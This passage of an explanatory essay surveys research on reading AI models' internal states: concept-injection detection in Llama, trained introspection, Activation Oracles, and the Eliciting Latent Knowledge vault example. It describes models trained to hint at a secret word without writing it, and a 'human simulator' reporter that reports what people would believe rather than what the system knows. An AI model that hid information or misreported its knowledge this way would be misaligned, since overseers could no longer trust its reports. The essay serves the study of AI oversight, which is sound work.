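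Asking a model where an injection occurred, instead of whether one occurred, avoids the lean towards "yes" that injections cause. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) first tried the yes/no question on Llama 3.1 8B. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", it appeared to detect up to 97.3% of injections. But this was entirely a general lean towards "yes", because the same injections shifted the model's logits just as far towards "yes" when the question was whether people can breathe underwater without equipment (by 3.22, compared with 3.19 for the question about the injection).

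They then showed the model ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which sentence it was. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These are discrimination tasks, so the model doesn't need a name for the concept, and a misplaced threshold can't hide what the model detects. The yes/no result therefore did not show an ability that the model could use in its answers.

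The ability is limited, however. The 88% comes from the best of 77 combinations of layer and strength, and accuracy fell to chance for injections after about layer 8. Such an early injection may change how the model reads the sentence, so the model could simply choose the sentence that looks odd. Singh and colleagues' objection applies to this result too.

Training can greatly improve detection and naming of injected concepts. Macar and colleagues report that Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name up to 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that correctly named an injection of "volcano", a concept that wasn't included in its fine-tuning. The models already had the words but had to learn to use them to report injections. Training on the task also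 makes it harder to tell what the models could do before.

### Tools that describe activations

Researchers can also train one model to describe another's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started with a copy of the model they wanted to examine, the target. They gave the copy a prompt with placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They then added the target's activations at the placeholders, just after the copy's second layer, and trained the copy to answer.

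The oracle trained on about a million examples. In some, it answered questions about instructions the target had received, and in others it answered yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicted the words before or after the passage that had produced the activations.

An oracle can give a correct answer without revealing anything new about the target. Activations contain a lot of information about the input text, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, as any other model could. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier tools for this problem. On a set of simple factual questions about Llama's activations, the better tool was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the text and the question. For another model, Ministral, answers from the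 text alone were right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the tool's answers.

Li and colleagues then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, whose details the describing model couldn't know. When the details fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, the tool gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and invented details, neither tool answered any question correctly.

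In the reverse test, they taught the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target, so a faithful description of the target's activations could not have contained those facts. The better tool's answers were still right 27% of the time on average, compared with 24% when both models had learned the facts. Guessing may account for much of this accuracy, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

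Activation Oracles have since passed a harder test. Karvonen and colleagues used target models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The prompt didn't contain the word, and the oracle came from a version of the model without the secret. It found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The oracle evidently conveyed something that the prompt didn't reveal. But the secret word was an ordinary noun, so the test doesn't show how well an oracle describes a state that has no common name.

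In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles often invent details or give vague answers. They attribute some of the vagueness to training questions that couldn't be answered from the activations. An oracle can therefore be vague because training rewarded vague answers, even if its vocabulary includes more precise words.

To reduce made-up answers, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept an answer only when at least eight of the ten agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left them with an answer for only 19.4% of the items.

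An oracle's own threshold can also be misplaced. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle whether a model was being sycophantic, it often defaulted to "No" and was right only 50% of the time, although its logits had an AUC of 0.83.

Bauer and colleagues are more optimistic about *natural language autoencoders*, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The reconstruction error gives some idea of how much the words leave out. But a good reconstruction wouldn't prove that people could understand the description, because the two models might use ordinary words in unusual ways.

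### Translating what a model knows

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a more general version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system might predict both correctly, but a person who saw only the predicted image would think the diamond was safe.

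To find out what the system represents, researchers could train a *reporter*, which reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases where people can determine the answer. The resulting reporter might be a *direct translator*, which answers according to what the system represents, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person looking at the camera image would believe and gives that as its answer.

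| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph | The diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only in the last case. If nobody discovers the trick, people will label that case "yes", and training will favour the human simulator. If researchers leave such cases out, nothing in the training data favours the direct translator.

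Rewarding simplicity may not help either, because the system may represent the world so differently from people that translating its knowledge is more complicated than predicting what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising complexity or computing time, and described situations in which each would fail.

Li and colleagues' experiments resemble this problem, although their tools drew on the describing model's own knowledge instead of simulating a person. A tool that relied on stereotypes looked accurate as long as the stereotypes matched what the target had learned. The shuffled biographies exposed this reliance, just as a known case of camera tampering would expose a human simulator. Li and colleagues could run this test because they had chosen the facts, and concept injection has the same advantage. Researchers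 couldn't test a tool this way on something that a system knew but no person did.

In the vault example, the human simulator gives the wrong answer because it follows what a person would believe instead of what the system represents. A coarse vocabulary isn't the cause, since the question uses ordinary words and both reporters can answer "yes" or "no". A larger vocabulary would only let the simulator describe the mistaken belief in more detail.

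Vocabulary matters more when no human word matches the distinction the system makes. Suppose the system represents the diamond only as an arrangement of atoms, and a thief replaces the stone a few atoms at a time. The system may track every step, while "the diamond is still there" becomes neither clearly true nor clearly false. Even an honest reporter has to decide where to draw the line. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such cases aside and concentrated on questions with a clear answer in human terms, which they considered hard enough.

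An answer in coarse words can also be correct but incomplete. If a thief takes the diamond, copies its serial number and puts it back, the direct translator still answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the room. The system may represent the theft in detail, and the reporter could describe it in ordinary language, but only if someone asks a broader question.

People and the system might need a new word for a distinction that ordinary language can't describe. They would still have to teach the word using examples that people could check, but a human simulator could also learn to use it correctly in all of those examples.
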